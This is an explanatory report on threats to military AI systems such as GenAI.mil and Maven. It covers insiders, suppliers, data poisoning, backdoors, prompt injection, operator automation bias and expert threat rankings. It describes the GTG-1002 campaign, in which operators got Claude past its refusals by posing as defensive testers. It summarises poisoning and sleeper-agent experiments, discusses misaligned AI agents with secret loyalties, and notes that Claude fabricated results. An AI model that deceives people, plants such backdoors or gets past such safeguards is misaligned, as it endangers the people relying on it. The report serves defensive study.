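# Threats to military AI systems from adversaries, suppliers, insiders and the manipulation of operators

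## Military AI systems and the points at which they can be attacked

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to search intelligence, recognise objects in drone and satellite imagery, plan operations, manage supplies and select targets. Most of these programs are decision-support systems that rank, summarise or recommend while a person makes the decision. An operator is the analyst, planner, commander or weapons crew member who acts on what an AI system shows. A threat actor is a person, group, state or system that could deliberately harm an AI system or its users. Threat actors can attack these systems at several points because a model learns from data that many people handle, runs on chips and software from many firms, and informs an operator who may not check its output.

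Gwanhoo Lee, a professor of information technology at American University, told Medill on the Hill that models trained in controlled settings may behave unpredictably in war, especially if adversaries interfere with them. An adversary would choose the time and target of that interference, whereas accidental faults occur by chance.

### Systems in use

GenAI.mil, a site that gives staff access to commercial chatbots, has more users than any other AI system at the US Department of Defense, which the current administration calls the Department of War. It launched on 9 December 2025 with Google's Gemini (Arroyo, 2025, *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform*). It is cleared for controlled unclassified information, which is not secret but which the government does not release freely. On 31 August 2026 the department added military versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's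 Grok (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

Officials have counted GenAI.mil's users in different ways. In April 2026 an official gave a figure of 1.2 million unique users (DefenseScoop, 2026). In June Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, claimed that 1.5 million of its 3.5 million people were using AI "every day" (DefenseScoop, 2026). The daily figure is hard to credit, because a Department of War notice that same month counted just over 1.6 million people who had ever used the platform and "tens of millions" of prompts over six months, or about sixty prompts per person at most. ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil* gave 1.7 million unique users at the end of August. The latest figure, from late September, is more than 2 million users in one week (Graham, 2026).

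Staff had also built hundreds of thousands of agents on the platform by June. An agent is a program in which a language model carries out a series of steps, such as searching files and filling in a form, with some freedom to choose the steps. Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force, described an agent that his team built alongside soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division. It cut a cyber task from 100 hours to 15, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*.

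The Maven Smart System, developed by the data-analysis company Palantir, is much closer to combat. The fullest public account of it is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. Maven gathers intelligence feeds onto one map; US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision models find possible targets in drone or satellite video and put a yellow box around each. A user can select a detection, compare the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the strike and watch the result. Maven's language models answer questions about documents, look for patterns across thousands of detections and suggest courses of action. Another tool lets people who aren't programmers build new functions without writing code.

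CSIS estimates that Maven has roughly 80,000 users, inferring this from a reported 20,000 in May 2025 and Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that defense officials say the system helped them identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours and processes about 6 million pages of text a day. These figures measure tempo and don't show how many of the targets were the right ones. Every US combatant command now uses Maven, and it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, according to the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, in Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). Under an agreement of 1 October 2026, any Marine Corps unit can obtain accounts on any applicable network. Before that, only certain commands had access, and only through the military's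 secret-level network.

Commercial language models reached classified networks through the same route. In November 2024, Palantir announced that it would bring Anthropic's model Claude to those networks, and Claude came to supply Maven's language functions. In 2026, the Pentagon moved to exclude Anthropic over the company's limits on use, but it stopped using Claude only months later, according to Ubirata Online's *Pentagon encerra uso de ferramentas de IA da Anthropic*, a Brazilian report that relays the BBC's. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have since reached their own agreements. In a commentary for Federal News Network, Roslyn Layton added Nvidia for computing hardware, Reflection for models whose weights are open to inspection, and Microsoft, Oracle and AWS for deployment. All of these firms belong to the AI supply chain, which consists of the chips, software, datasets, pretrained models,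 services and firms that an AI system depends on. Layton welcomed the longer list because it reduces dependence on any one firm. It also means that the Pentagon has to trust the employees and software of more firms.

Some recognition software runs on the drone itself, where it can work without a radio link. In an October announcement carried by Soldier Systems (2026), the firm OKSI and a division of Qualcomm described software that detects and recognises objects on a commercial Qualcomm processor. The processor runs the Linux operating system and works with widely used open-source vision software. The announcement comes from a vendor and gives no number of aircraft, but it shows how much of a military product can come from civilian parts.

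Other armed forces are buying similar systems. NATO acquired its own version of Maven for Allied Command Operations on 25 March 2025, according to Update Gamers' *Project Maven*, a copy of a Wikipedia article. Layton says China's military uses technology from firms including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent for target recognition, war-gaming and command.

American documents from late 2026 may call AI "super intelligence". President Trump ordered agencies in September to use that term, and in November the Pentagon renamed its Chief Digital and AI Office accordingly. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* reported no change to the programmes themselves.

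### The January 2026 memorandum and the time left for checking

American adoption is driven by a memorandum of 9 January 2026 in which the Department of War (2026) set out to become an "AI-first" force. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who signed it, ordered seven projects, including GenAI.mil "at all classification levels" and a network of agents for battle management. He told the AI office to get the newest commercial models into use within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying them. A monthly Barrier Removal Board may waive any requirement not set by statute. Officials who refuse the AI office's requests for data must justify the refusal within seven days. Hegseth stated that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment."

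Existing checks take far longer than 30 days. Before software may run on a military network, an official must grant it an authority to operate. Courtney (2026) found in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* that this routinely takes three to six months or more in the Army, Navy and Air Force. Stanley has said that going from a call for proposals to that authority "could be 18 months". To meet the new deadline, officials must do the same checks faster, accept another service's checks, or drop some. Frequent replacement also makes models harder to check, because tests of last month's model are weak evidence about this month's. Wider data access means that an attacker who steals one account can reach more files.

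Hegseth would reply that delay is dangerous too. In a speech published by Air University, he said that barriers in testing and authorisation now count as "operational risks". This argument has some merit, because a force that can replace a model in days can also remove a compromised one in days, and the memorandum requires designs that let another firm's component be swapped in. Some testing also remains. The Council on Foreign Relations describes a later presidential approach that brings testing in-house and writes assurance into contracts. Deployment has also been slower than the deadline requires, at least for new suppliers. The Pentagon had announced plans for ChatGPT and Grok on GenAI.mil by April, but neither arrived until the end of August.

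Much depends on whether the testers can keep up. The Brennan Center for Justice found that Hegseth halved the staff of the Pentagon's operational test office, according to 3DTested, which appears to repost other outlets' news. Courtney objects that the Barrier Removal Board deals with obstacles one at a time, after they arise, and argues that the services need a standing process for accepting models that another service has tested.

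### One invented system, from sensor to decision

In a hypothetical example, a targeting cell, the staff group that selects and checks targets for a commander, uses an assistant to summarise surveillance reports every hour. Ubirata Online describes a real case of similar work, in which analysts fed satellite and drone imagery from Maven into language models, partly to draft summaries that went up the chain of command.

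**Collection.** Drones, radars, patrols and intercepted messages produce the reports. Sensor crews, analysts, network administrators and allied units that share intelligence all have access to them and could change a time, place or description. An adversary can also influence the reports without an account, because it controls part of what the sensors see. For example, it can park decoys or write messages that it expects someone to intercept.

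**Training.** A commercial developer first trains a general model on an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web. A contractor then trains it further on several thousand old surveillance reports, each paired with a good summary. Training produces the model weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. The developer's engineers and the contractor's staff have access to this stage, as does, indirectly, anyone who publishes on the web. Any of them could attempt data poisoning, which means putting chosen material into the training data so that the trained model misbehaves. This might create a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that the model shows only when a particular signal, the trigger, is present. For example, the cell's assistant could summarise perfectly in every test and leave out missile launchers only when a report contains the trigger.

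**Delivery.** The developer packages the weights with software libraries, and a cloud company and an integrator carry the package onto the classified network. Employees of all three could swap or alter files, and so could the volunteers who maintain an open-source library. The defence is provenance, a verifiable record of where a component came from and who changed it. Courtney recommends that programmes also require an AI bill of materials, a list of the models, datasets and software in a system. These records help a unit check whether it holds a component reported as compromised, but they cannot reveal poisoning that happened before the record began.

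**Setting up and updating.** A captain in the cell connects the assistant to its report folders, writes its standing instructions and lets it post to the shared map. The captain, the administrators and the integrator's support staff can change all of these settings. Any of them could become an insider, someone who does harm with authorised access, on purpose or by accident. Giving the assistant access to a single folder it shouldn't read would be enough. New model versions arrive about once a month, and each can be attacked during training and delivery, just as the first version could. Whoever controls the update channel can change the assistant at every headquarters at once.

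**Use.** Every hour the assistant reads whatever has come in, including captured documents and public posts that the adversary may have written. This material can contain a prompt injection, which is text that the model is meant to summarise but treats as an instruction. The injection changes only the summary. The model's weights stay as the developer shipped them, so a check of the software would find nothing wrong.

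**Decision.** A major has a few minutes to read an AI assistant's summary and recommend a strike. She can open the original reports, but that takes time, and the assistant's summaries have been accurate all week. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. A threat actor can exploit it, for instance by flooding the targeting cell with so many reports that nobody opens the originals. There may also be few colleagues to catch the error. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000 people with roughly 20, according to an assessment that CSIS quotes.

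### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security engineers classify the damage from such attacks by which property the system loses. One such property is confidentiality, which means that only authorised people can learn what a system holds. AI complicates this because a model can infer information that no single file contains. Garrett Lee, who sells security products for Broadcom, described to MeriTalk a hypothetical assistant with access to separately protected records on maintenance, supplies, equipment and deployments. When asked which units will struggle over the next 60 days, the assistant produces a list of weak points that nobody had written down. An enemy would need to steal only that list, not the underlying records.

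Integrity is the property that data, weights and software have not been altered without authorization. The targeting cell loses it if someone tampers with the weights so that the summaries omit missile launchers. Such a failure can last a long time because the screen looks the same as it did before.

Availability means that people can use the system when they need it. If an attacker cuts Maven's data links during an operation, planners lose the map, the detections and the strike tools together, and they may no longer have the older systems that Maven replaced. A supplier can cause the same loss without an attack. Michael admitted that the Pentagon had been "single-threaded on one vendor" for language models on classified networks, and could not quickly switch on others.

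Protecting the integrity of a military AI assistant can reduce its availability. A commander who suspects tampering may shut the assistant down. An adversary might be content with that outcome, and would then only need to make tampering seem plausible.

### Judging a threat

A threat assessment combines an actor's intent, capability and access with the consequence if the actor succeeds. A foreign intelligence service may want the targeting cell to overlook its launchers. It probably has the engineers to attempt this but has no account on the classified network, so it needs a supplier, a recruit or a planted document. A contractor who labels training reports has access every working day and almost always has no wish to harm anyone. Neither is much of a danger alone, but the threat is far greater if the service recruits the contractor. The consequence depends on how the system's output is used.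 Omitting a sentence from a weekly supply digest is a nuisance, but the same omission in a strike recommendation may lead to deaths. Defenders can map access and consequence, but they usually have to infer intent.

The evidence for these judgements is uneven. Experts can assess intent and consider attacks that nobody has tried yet, but they may share the same wrong assumption. Laboratory experiments can show that an attack works on a particular model under stated conditions, but not whether anyone could get close enough to a fielded system to use it. A recorded compromise shows that someone did get close enough, though usually to a civilian system, and attacks that nobody noticed go unrecorded. Courts test evidence about who did what, but judges rule on legal questions, such as whether an official followed a statute, and seldom on how secure a model is. Espionage cases reveal how insiders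 gained access and what motivated them, but only for the insiders whom investigators caught. In studies of operators, researchers can measure how far people follow bad machine advice, usually with volunteers who know that no one will die. Exercises on whole systems come closest to real conditions. In these, a red team, which is a group authorised to attack a system to find its weaknesses, targets the software and its users together. Armed forces keep many of the results secret, and a red team's failure to get in does not prove that a better-funded attacker would also fail.

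## Expert assessments of who would attack military AI, and why

Few attacks on military AI have become public, so experts mostly judge who might attempt one by asking what each kind of actor wants, can do and stands to lose. In *AI Integrity*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) did this for deliberate tampering with the most advanced general-purpose models. They focus on integrity because they find that government and industry neglect it. Companies already work on availability because an outage immediately costs them revenue, and other researchers have mapped the theft of model weights.

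### Sabotage and subversion

Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks by what the attacker wants from the model. Sabotage makes the model worse, for example by poisoning its training data so that it reasons badly or wastes computing power. Subversion makes the model serve the attacker's goals. If someone sabotaged the targeting cell's assistant from the earlier example, all its summaries would get worse, and a tester with a few hundred old reports would probably notice. The same tester might not notice if someone had subverted the assistant to leave out launchers.

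The mildest form of subversion is a systematic political bias, such as favouring the positions of the Chinese Communist Party. Evaluators can find this by asking many political questions, because the bias shows every time, although they may disagree about what a neutral answer is. A backdoor is harder to find because evaluators may never happen on the trigger. Banerjee and Aarne give the example of an autonomous drone that works normally until it detects a certain visual marker and then fails to engage. The most severe form is a secret loyalty, in which the model itself schemes for the attacker across many situations and needs no trigger. Banerjee and Aarne judge that current models lack the intelligence, independence and situational awareness to do this, but may gain them soon.

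Some experts consider sabotage unlikely for now, because the United States and China are not in an urgent race to build AI and because AI is not yet instrumental to weapons development. They expect that to change, and point out that states have sabotaged military technology before, as in the Stuxnet malware attack on Iran's nuclear programme. Sabotage may already be likely for decision-support systems. Iran had an obvious motive to degrade Maven when US forces used it to choose targets in Iran, whether or not AI helps anyone design weapons.

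An attacker's chance of success also depends on which stage of training they can reach. An outsider who publishes poisoned text on the web cannot control whether the developer's filters remove it before pre-training, the first and largest stage. In post-training, developers refine the model on smaller, mostly private datasets. An attacker usually needs inside access to poison these, but with that access they can study the filters beforehand and are more likely to succeed.

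### Four kinds of attacker

Banerjee and Aarne compare states, insiders, terrorist organisations and misaligned AI agents, which are AI systems whose goals differ from those their developers intended.

| Actor | Motive | Skill and resources | Access | Deterrent | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States | Geopolitical competition, intelligence, sabotage | Very high, with few budget limits | Network intrusion, recruited insiders, suppliers, social engineering | Diplomatic costs, sanctions, retaliation | Most likely of the four |
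| Insiders | Ideology, foreign recruitment, personal grievance | Detailed knowledge of the system, but only their own access and expertise | Direct, to training data and infrastructure | Criminal prosecution | Moderately likely |
| Terrorist organisations | Political aims, military advantage | Minimal to moderate skill, tight budgets | Poisoning of public datasets | Military retaliation, prosecution | Moderately likely to try, less likely than a state to succeed |
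| Misaligned AI agents | Goals that emerged in training | Depends on the model | Direct, where developers use AI to build AI | Retraining, modification or shutdown | Current models probably incapable; possible in the near future |

States are the most likely attackers because they have the motive, the means and a record of comparable operations, such as the Triton malware, which targeted industrial control systems. But they have a limited stock of zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to the vendor, and may not want to use one on a minor target. The risk that the victim will trace the attack and retaliate also deters them, though much less if the two countries are already at war.

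Insider and state threats overlap because intelligence services recruit employees. Banerjee and Aarne worry most about executives, who can override security controls and present unusual access as a business need. They also worry about junior engineers, who handle training data and weights directly and attract less notice. Prosecution may deter both groups, but the law does not clearly cover every case. The US Economic Espionage Act clearly covers work for a foreign government, but Banerjee and Aarne know of no court ruling that settles whether the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers an authorised employee who subverts a model for private reasons.

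Banerjee and Aarne expect terrorist organisations to manage only crude poisoning of public datasets, which they call relatively easy to detect. Their own arithmetic makes that doubtful. They start from a laboratory finding that about 250 poisoned documents, or some 287,000 tokens (the word fragments a model reads), can plant a backdoor. If a filter removed 99.9% of the poison, the attacker would have to publish a thousand times as much, or about 287 million tokens. That would still be only 0.00029% of a very large model's training data. A small group could plausibly use a language model to write the 250,000 documents required. It would have more trouble controlling what the target model learned from them and getting the trigger into the inputs of a copy used by the military.

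The rankings also fit some military systems better than others, because Banerjee and Aarne studied only frontier models. These include the chatbots on GenAI.mil but not a small recognition program that runs on a drone's own processor. A small contractor can train such a program and may have weaker security than a large AI company, so insiders and suppliers could be a bigger part of the threat than the table suggests.

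### Criminals who might sell access

Financially motivated criminals are missing from the table because Banerjee and Aarne think that tampering with a model takes too much skill for too little money, and that ransomware and stealing data or weights pay better. They consider one exception, in which an attacker buys shares and then poisons the models that financial firms use for trading advice so that they favour those shares. They reject it because the attacker could not predict how far traders would follow the advice, would have to time the purchases well, and might attract regulators' attention.

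This reasoning holds for a criminal who has to carry out the whole attack and profit from its effects, but it is weaker for one who sells a stolen login to a state. The seller needs only ordinary skill at breaking into networks, and the state does the difficult work on the model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) raises a similar possibility for stolen AI research, which a thief without the computers or engineers to use it could sell to someone who has them.

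This argument rests on incentives, not on a recorded sale of access to a military AI system, but it is still a good reason to count criminals as possible suppliers to states. For example, if someone steals passwords from a contractor that labels training reports, investigators should check the contractor's reports as well as its bank accounts.

### RAND's five tiers of attacker

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, writing for RAND, an American research organisation, built on a scale from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). The scale sorts operations by the resources behind them. RAND explains each tier, or "operational capacity" (OC), by describing a team that could do roughly comparable work.

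| Tier | Comparable team | Time | Budget up to | Typical actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some security expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One broadly capable security professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with fewer resources but more access | Several months | $1 million | Criminal syndicates, well-resourced terrorists, disgruntled employees |
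| OC4 | 100 people with varied skills, including human intelligence, and state support | A year | $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states |

Defenders can use this scale to ask how much a state would spend on a particular target, which is more useful than asking whether the state is hostile. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of operations reach OC5. A state would seldom have reason to use an OC5 operation against a supply chatbot, but it might use one against Maven.

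RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts and had them rate 38 methods of attack, from social engineering to armed break-ins, on a scale from 1 to 5. Each score estimates how likely a single operation from a given tier is to succeed. The imagined target was an average technology company with basic security, so the scores do not apply directly to a classified network. RAND also warns that repeated attempts raise the odds. If each attempt had a 2% chance of success and the attempts were independent, 100 of them would give an 87% chance of at least one success.

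RAND designed the scale for the theft of weights and did not include data poisoning. Anyone who uses it for tampering must assume that an actor who can steal a model can also alter it. That may be true of an intruder on the developer's network, but someone who publishes poisoned text on the web does not have to break in, so the tiers probably overstate what that attack requires.

In 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the five tiers and applied them to the theft of research know-how, such as new training techniques. They listed 44 methods of attack, six of them new. The 20 experts at their workshop rated several methods as feasible even for OC1, including the use of exposed passwords, misconfigured systems, former employees and compromised software components. These methods succeed mainly because of the defender's mistakes, which even weak attackers have many chances to find in a military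 AI system with many contractors.

### US intelligence on China, Russia, Iran and North Korea

The U.S. Intelligence Community's unclassified *Annual Threat Assessment* (2026), published in March, looks mainly one year ahead. Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, presented its main judgements to Congress in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI* (2026). She said the agencies expect all four countries, along with ransomware groups, to keep trying to break into government and private networks to collect intelligence, prepare for later disruption and make money.

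The agencies consider China and Russia the most persistent and active cyber threats. They also call China the most capable competitor in AI and believe it aims to replace the United States as the world leader by 2030. North Korea's cyber programme is "sophisticated and agile", and its cryptocurrency thefts probably brought in $2 billion in 2025, part of which pays for weapons. Because North Korea already steals for profit, it is harder to rule out a state attacker on the grounds that the motive is money. Iran was fighting the United States when Gabbard spoke, and had lost most of its conventional military power. Diplomatic consequences would hardly deter it, and a cyberattack may be one of its few remaining ways to strike back.

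Gabbard said the four countries cooperate selectively and mostly in pairs, so defenders should not assume that one country will share stolen access with the others.

Gabbard did not mention any attempt to tamper with an American AI model. The agencies are concerned with intrusions into networks, and they discuss AI mainly as a tool that makes attackers and defenders faster. Gabbard's example was a campaign in August 2025 in which "cyber actors" used an AI tool to extort governments, health services and religious institutions. Defense One (2026) found that AI was far more prominent in the assessment than in 2024 and 2025, but more as a part of other threats than as a separate one.

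The order in which the assessment lists threats is also a poor guide to how dangerous each one is. Gabbard explained that the assessment follows the priorities of the president's National Security Strategy, and it begins with borders and drug trafficking. A commentary in The National Interest (2026) praised the analysis of cyber threats but complained that the agencies hedged on specific operations that adversaries were already running. Details of those operations would help most in judging who is trying to reach military AI now.

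### Chinese writing on the weaknesses of Chinese military AI

Chinese defence experts worry about many of the same weaknesses in their own forces. Bresnick (2024) analysed their arguments in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Many feared that military use of untrustworthy AI could start or escalate a conflict, kill civilians or target friendly forces. Several also doubted, according to CSET's summary, that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) could keep its networks secure in a high-intensity war, and they appeared worried about its weak testing standards.

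The PLA has sought to buy AI despite these doubts. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul examined thousands of the PLA's public requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024 and found that it was seeking AI for every domain of war, including decision-support systems.

The PLA also trains against deception. Defense One (2025) described an air force drone regiment that mixed real and fake targets into its drills in August 2023, so that pilots had to tell them apart. In April 2025 the military newspaper *PLA Daily* warned that commanders could come to depend on AI and amplify biases in its training data. It proposed adding deception to simulations so that commanders learn when to overrule the machine. *PLA Daily* has also called AI sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user at the expense of the facts, a "severe threat", as reported by Liu in *China’s military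 warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*. The Ministry of State Security, a civilian body, warned the public about data poisoning in August 2025, according to *Fact Check*, an article by Lan (2025) in the state magazine *Beijing Review*.

This writing is only indirect evidence about China as an attacker. A force that trains its crews to see through decoys presumably knows how to build good ones, and officials who warn of poisoned data understand why someone might poison an enemy's data. But the writing doesn't show that China plans to attack a particular American system. It may even suggest a reason for restraint, because China's own poorly tested systems would be exposed if attacks on military AI became normal.

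### The GTG-1002 campaign and the effect of AI on attackers

AI may also change which actors can reach each of RAND's tiers. The best-known case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group it labelled GTG-1002. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the main public account, reports that the group used Claude Code, a programming tool, against about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic did not report any military AI system among them, so the case concerns the use of AI as a weapon.

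The operators told Claude that they worked for security firms and were running defensive tests, and split the campaign into small tasks that each looked legitimate. Claude then mapped networks, found weaknesses, tested stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by intelligence value. People chose the targets and approved each escalation. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. It banned the accounts as it found them and spent ten days mapping the operation.

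If people supply only 10 to 20% of the effort, one operator can in principle direct as much work as five to ten people used to do. A pair of skilled hackers might then run an operation that RAND would place in OC3. RAND's definitions would still apply, because they compare operations with the work of a team and do not require an actual team of that size. RAND's lists of typical actors would need revision, and a terrorist group or small criminal gang could move up a tier. Banerjee and Aarne similarly expect many moderately skilled attackers to pose threats that once required a state.

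GTG-1002 is weak evidence for that last step. Anthropic describes the group as well resourced and professionally coordinated, so the case shows a capable actor saving labour. Anthropic's conclusion that less experienced groups can "potentially" do the same is an extrapolation, though the group's reliance on common open-source tools supports it. Claude also made things up, claiming to have passwords that did not work and presenting public information as important discoveries. The operators therefore had to check its results, which a novice would find harder.

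There are reasons to be cautious about Anthropic's account. The company could see only what happened inside Claude, and it inferred the 80 to 90% figure partly from the speed and volume of requests. It named no victims and published no technical traces, such as network addresses, that other defenders could use to check the account. It also sells the product it recommends for defence. MITRE, an American non-profit that keeps a widely used catalogue of cyberattacks, attributes the campaign only to an actor with a "likely China nexus".

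The errors of 2025 may be a poor guide to attackers now. When Anthropic announced the case, it said its evaluations showed AI's cyber capabilities doubling in six months. Its next reports cover many more groups. Malpedia, a malware index, lists 37 group labels under Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report, but that count does not measure how skilled the groups were or how much AI helped them.

### Limits of expert judgement

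Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A count of publicly known attacks would therefore underestimate the strongest attackers. The secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the experts exaggerate.

Experts also disagree most about the most capable attackers, who matter most here. RAND found much more agreement on what OC1 to OC3 attackers can do than on OC4 and OC5, the tiers that cover states' best operations. Experts also agreed little about human intelligence, supply-chain attacks and physical break-ins, all of which are plausible routes into a military system. Most agreed only that they were very uncertain about attacks specific to AI.

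The scores are less precise than they look. Most of RAND's experts commented on a minority of the methods, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so the researchers settled on what they called a "center of mass" of opinion. Fourteen of the 32 experts worked at frontier AI companies. For the 2026 study, experts marked each method as feasible or not, and the researchers converted the combined answers to a five-point scale. A high score on that scale may mean that most experts think an attack is possible, not that they think it usually works.

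Banerjee and Aarne call insiders "moderately likely" to attack and terrorist organisations "moderately likely" to try, but give no probabilities or time periods. One reader might take this as a 30% chance over ten years and another as 30% every year, which would make at least one attempt in ten years about 97% likely. A commander choosing between screening contractors and filtering data cannot use these ratings to compare the two risks, and nobody can check later whether the ranking was right.

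## Laboratory experiments on poisoned, backdoored and deceived models

Researchers can reduce the experts' uncertainty about attacks specific to AI by building a model, attacking it and counting how often the attack works. They usually give themselves whatever access the attack requires, so their results don't show how hard it is to get that access.

### How a few training examples create a backdoor

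Training adjusts a language model's weights to make the answers in its examples more likely. If some examples always pair a rare phrase with an unusual answer, the model learns to give that answer when the phrase appears. It still answers normally when the phrase is absent, because the other examples train it to do so.

In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), a small model learns to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly, even if the user suggests Quito. The attacker puts the words "Quartz ledger" in front of some training questions and changes the answers to those questions to agree with the user. After training, the model still corrects users who suggest Quito, but it agrees with them if the question begins with "Quartz ledger".

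Researchers describe such a model with two numbers. The attack success rate is the share of prompts containing the trigger on which the model misbehaves, close to 100% for a working backdoor. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary prompts that the model answers correctly. In this example, poisoning leaves it unchanged at about 88%, so an ordinary test would not reveal the backdoor.

Models that use software tools can hide a backdoor equally well. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), researchers planted backdoors that made models leak data through their tools. The models had 7 to 20 billion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. The triggers worked more than 94% of the time in every configuration, yet the models' scores on an ordinary conversation test fell by less than 1%.

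Backdoor triggers can take forms other than a fixed phrase. Earlier work reviewed in *You Are the Trigger* (2026) includes triggers made of several short strings scattered through a conversation. In another case, the trigger is fine-tuning the model (training it further for a narrower task). *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) describes attacks on both language models and object detectors in which compressing the model sets off the hidden behaviour. Engineers often compress a model to fit it on a drone's small processor, so they would need to test the compressed version as well as the original.

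### How much poison a model needs

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%, which would be an impractical amount of text for a large model. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. Each document contained some ordinary text, a trigger and a run of gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

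The team measured success by perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant the output was noticeably garbled. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 it raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The standard training set had about 20 tokens per model parameter, so these documents made up the following shares of it.

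| Model size | Training data | Poisoned tokens | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion tokens | 420,000 | 0.0035%, or one token in about 29,000 |
| 13 billion parameters | 260 billion tokens | 420,000 | 0.00016%, or one token in about 619,000 |

The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the attack required no more poisoned text. Banerjee and Aarne's estimate of how much text an outsider would have to publish would be about 50% higher if it used the figure of 420,000 tokens.

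In fine-tuning too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their percentage. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them. A given number of poisoned examples worked about as well among 100,000 clean examples as among 1,000. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo gave similar results. A military contractor therefore can't count on making a few poisoned examples harmless by adding more clean ones.

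One important limit of these findings is that gibberish is harmless and any user would notice it. The team also made a model switch from English to German, but did not test behaviour as complex as omitting one kind of weapon from a summary, which might take more examples to teach. A model with 13 billion parameters is also small compared with the largest commercial models, which can have hundreds of billions.

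### Backdoors that survive safety training

A backdoor planted early also has to survive post-training, which includes training to refuse harmful requests. Souly and colleagues did not test this, but they found that further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a rate that varied with how they had mixed in the poisoned data.

The best-known evidence that backdoors can survive safety training is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. They built models that behaved normally until a particular marker appeared in the prompt, then tried to train the bad behaviour away. A range of safety-training methods failed to remove it, according to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026). Souly and colleagues note that these backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models, but that Hubinger's team did not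 plant them during pre-training. The experiment is therefore better evidence about an insider at the developer than about someone who publishes poisoned web pages. Zhang and colleagues did plant gibberish backdoors during pre-training in 2024, and found that they persisted through two kinds of post-training. Their models had at most 7 billion parameters, and they trained the larger ones on less text than is usual for that size.

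Defenders have since made progress against sleeper agents. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a linear probe, a simple statistical test that uses a model's internal activity to estimate whether the model is about to misbehave. The probe's AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen bad case higher than a randomly chosen good one, was above 0.99. Guessing would give 0.5. The probe worked even when researchers built it without using the trigger. Another method, training a model to resist disturbances in its internal activity, made backdoors easier to remove without knowledge of the trigger. Both results come from models that researchers had poisoned themselves. An attacker who knew about a particular probe might train a backdoor to evade it.

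### Whether larger models are easier to poison

Several teams have found that larger models learn bad behaviour more readily. Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, used 100 poisoned examples to make models misjudge text that contained a chosen phrase. A model with 3 billion parameters made more than twice as many such errors as one with 770 million. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, extended the comparison to 24 models. Larger models were more susceptible in most of the model families tested, but less susceptible in Google's Gemma 2 family.

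In experiments by Souly and colleagues, the number of poisoned documents an attack required stayed about the same as models grew, rather than falling. They still conclude that large models are easier targets, because a bigger training set draws on more sources that an attacker could reach, while the attacker needs about the same number of poisoned documents.

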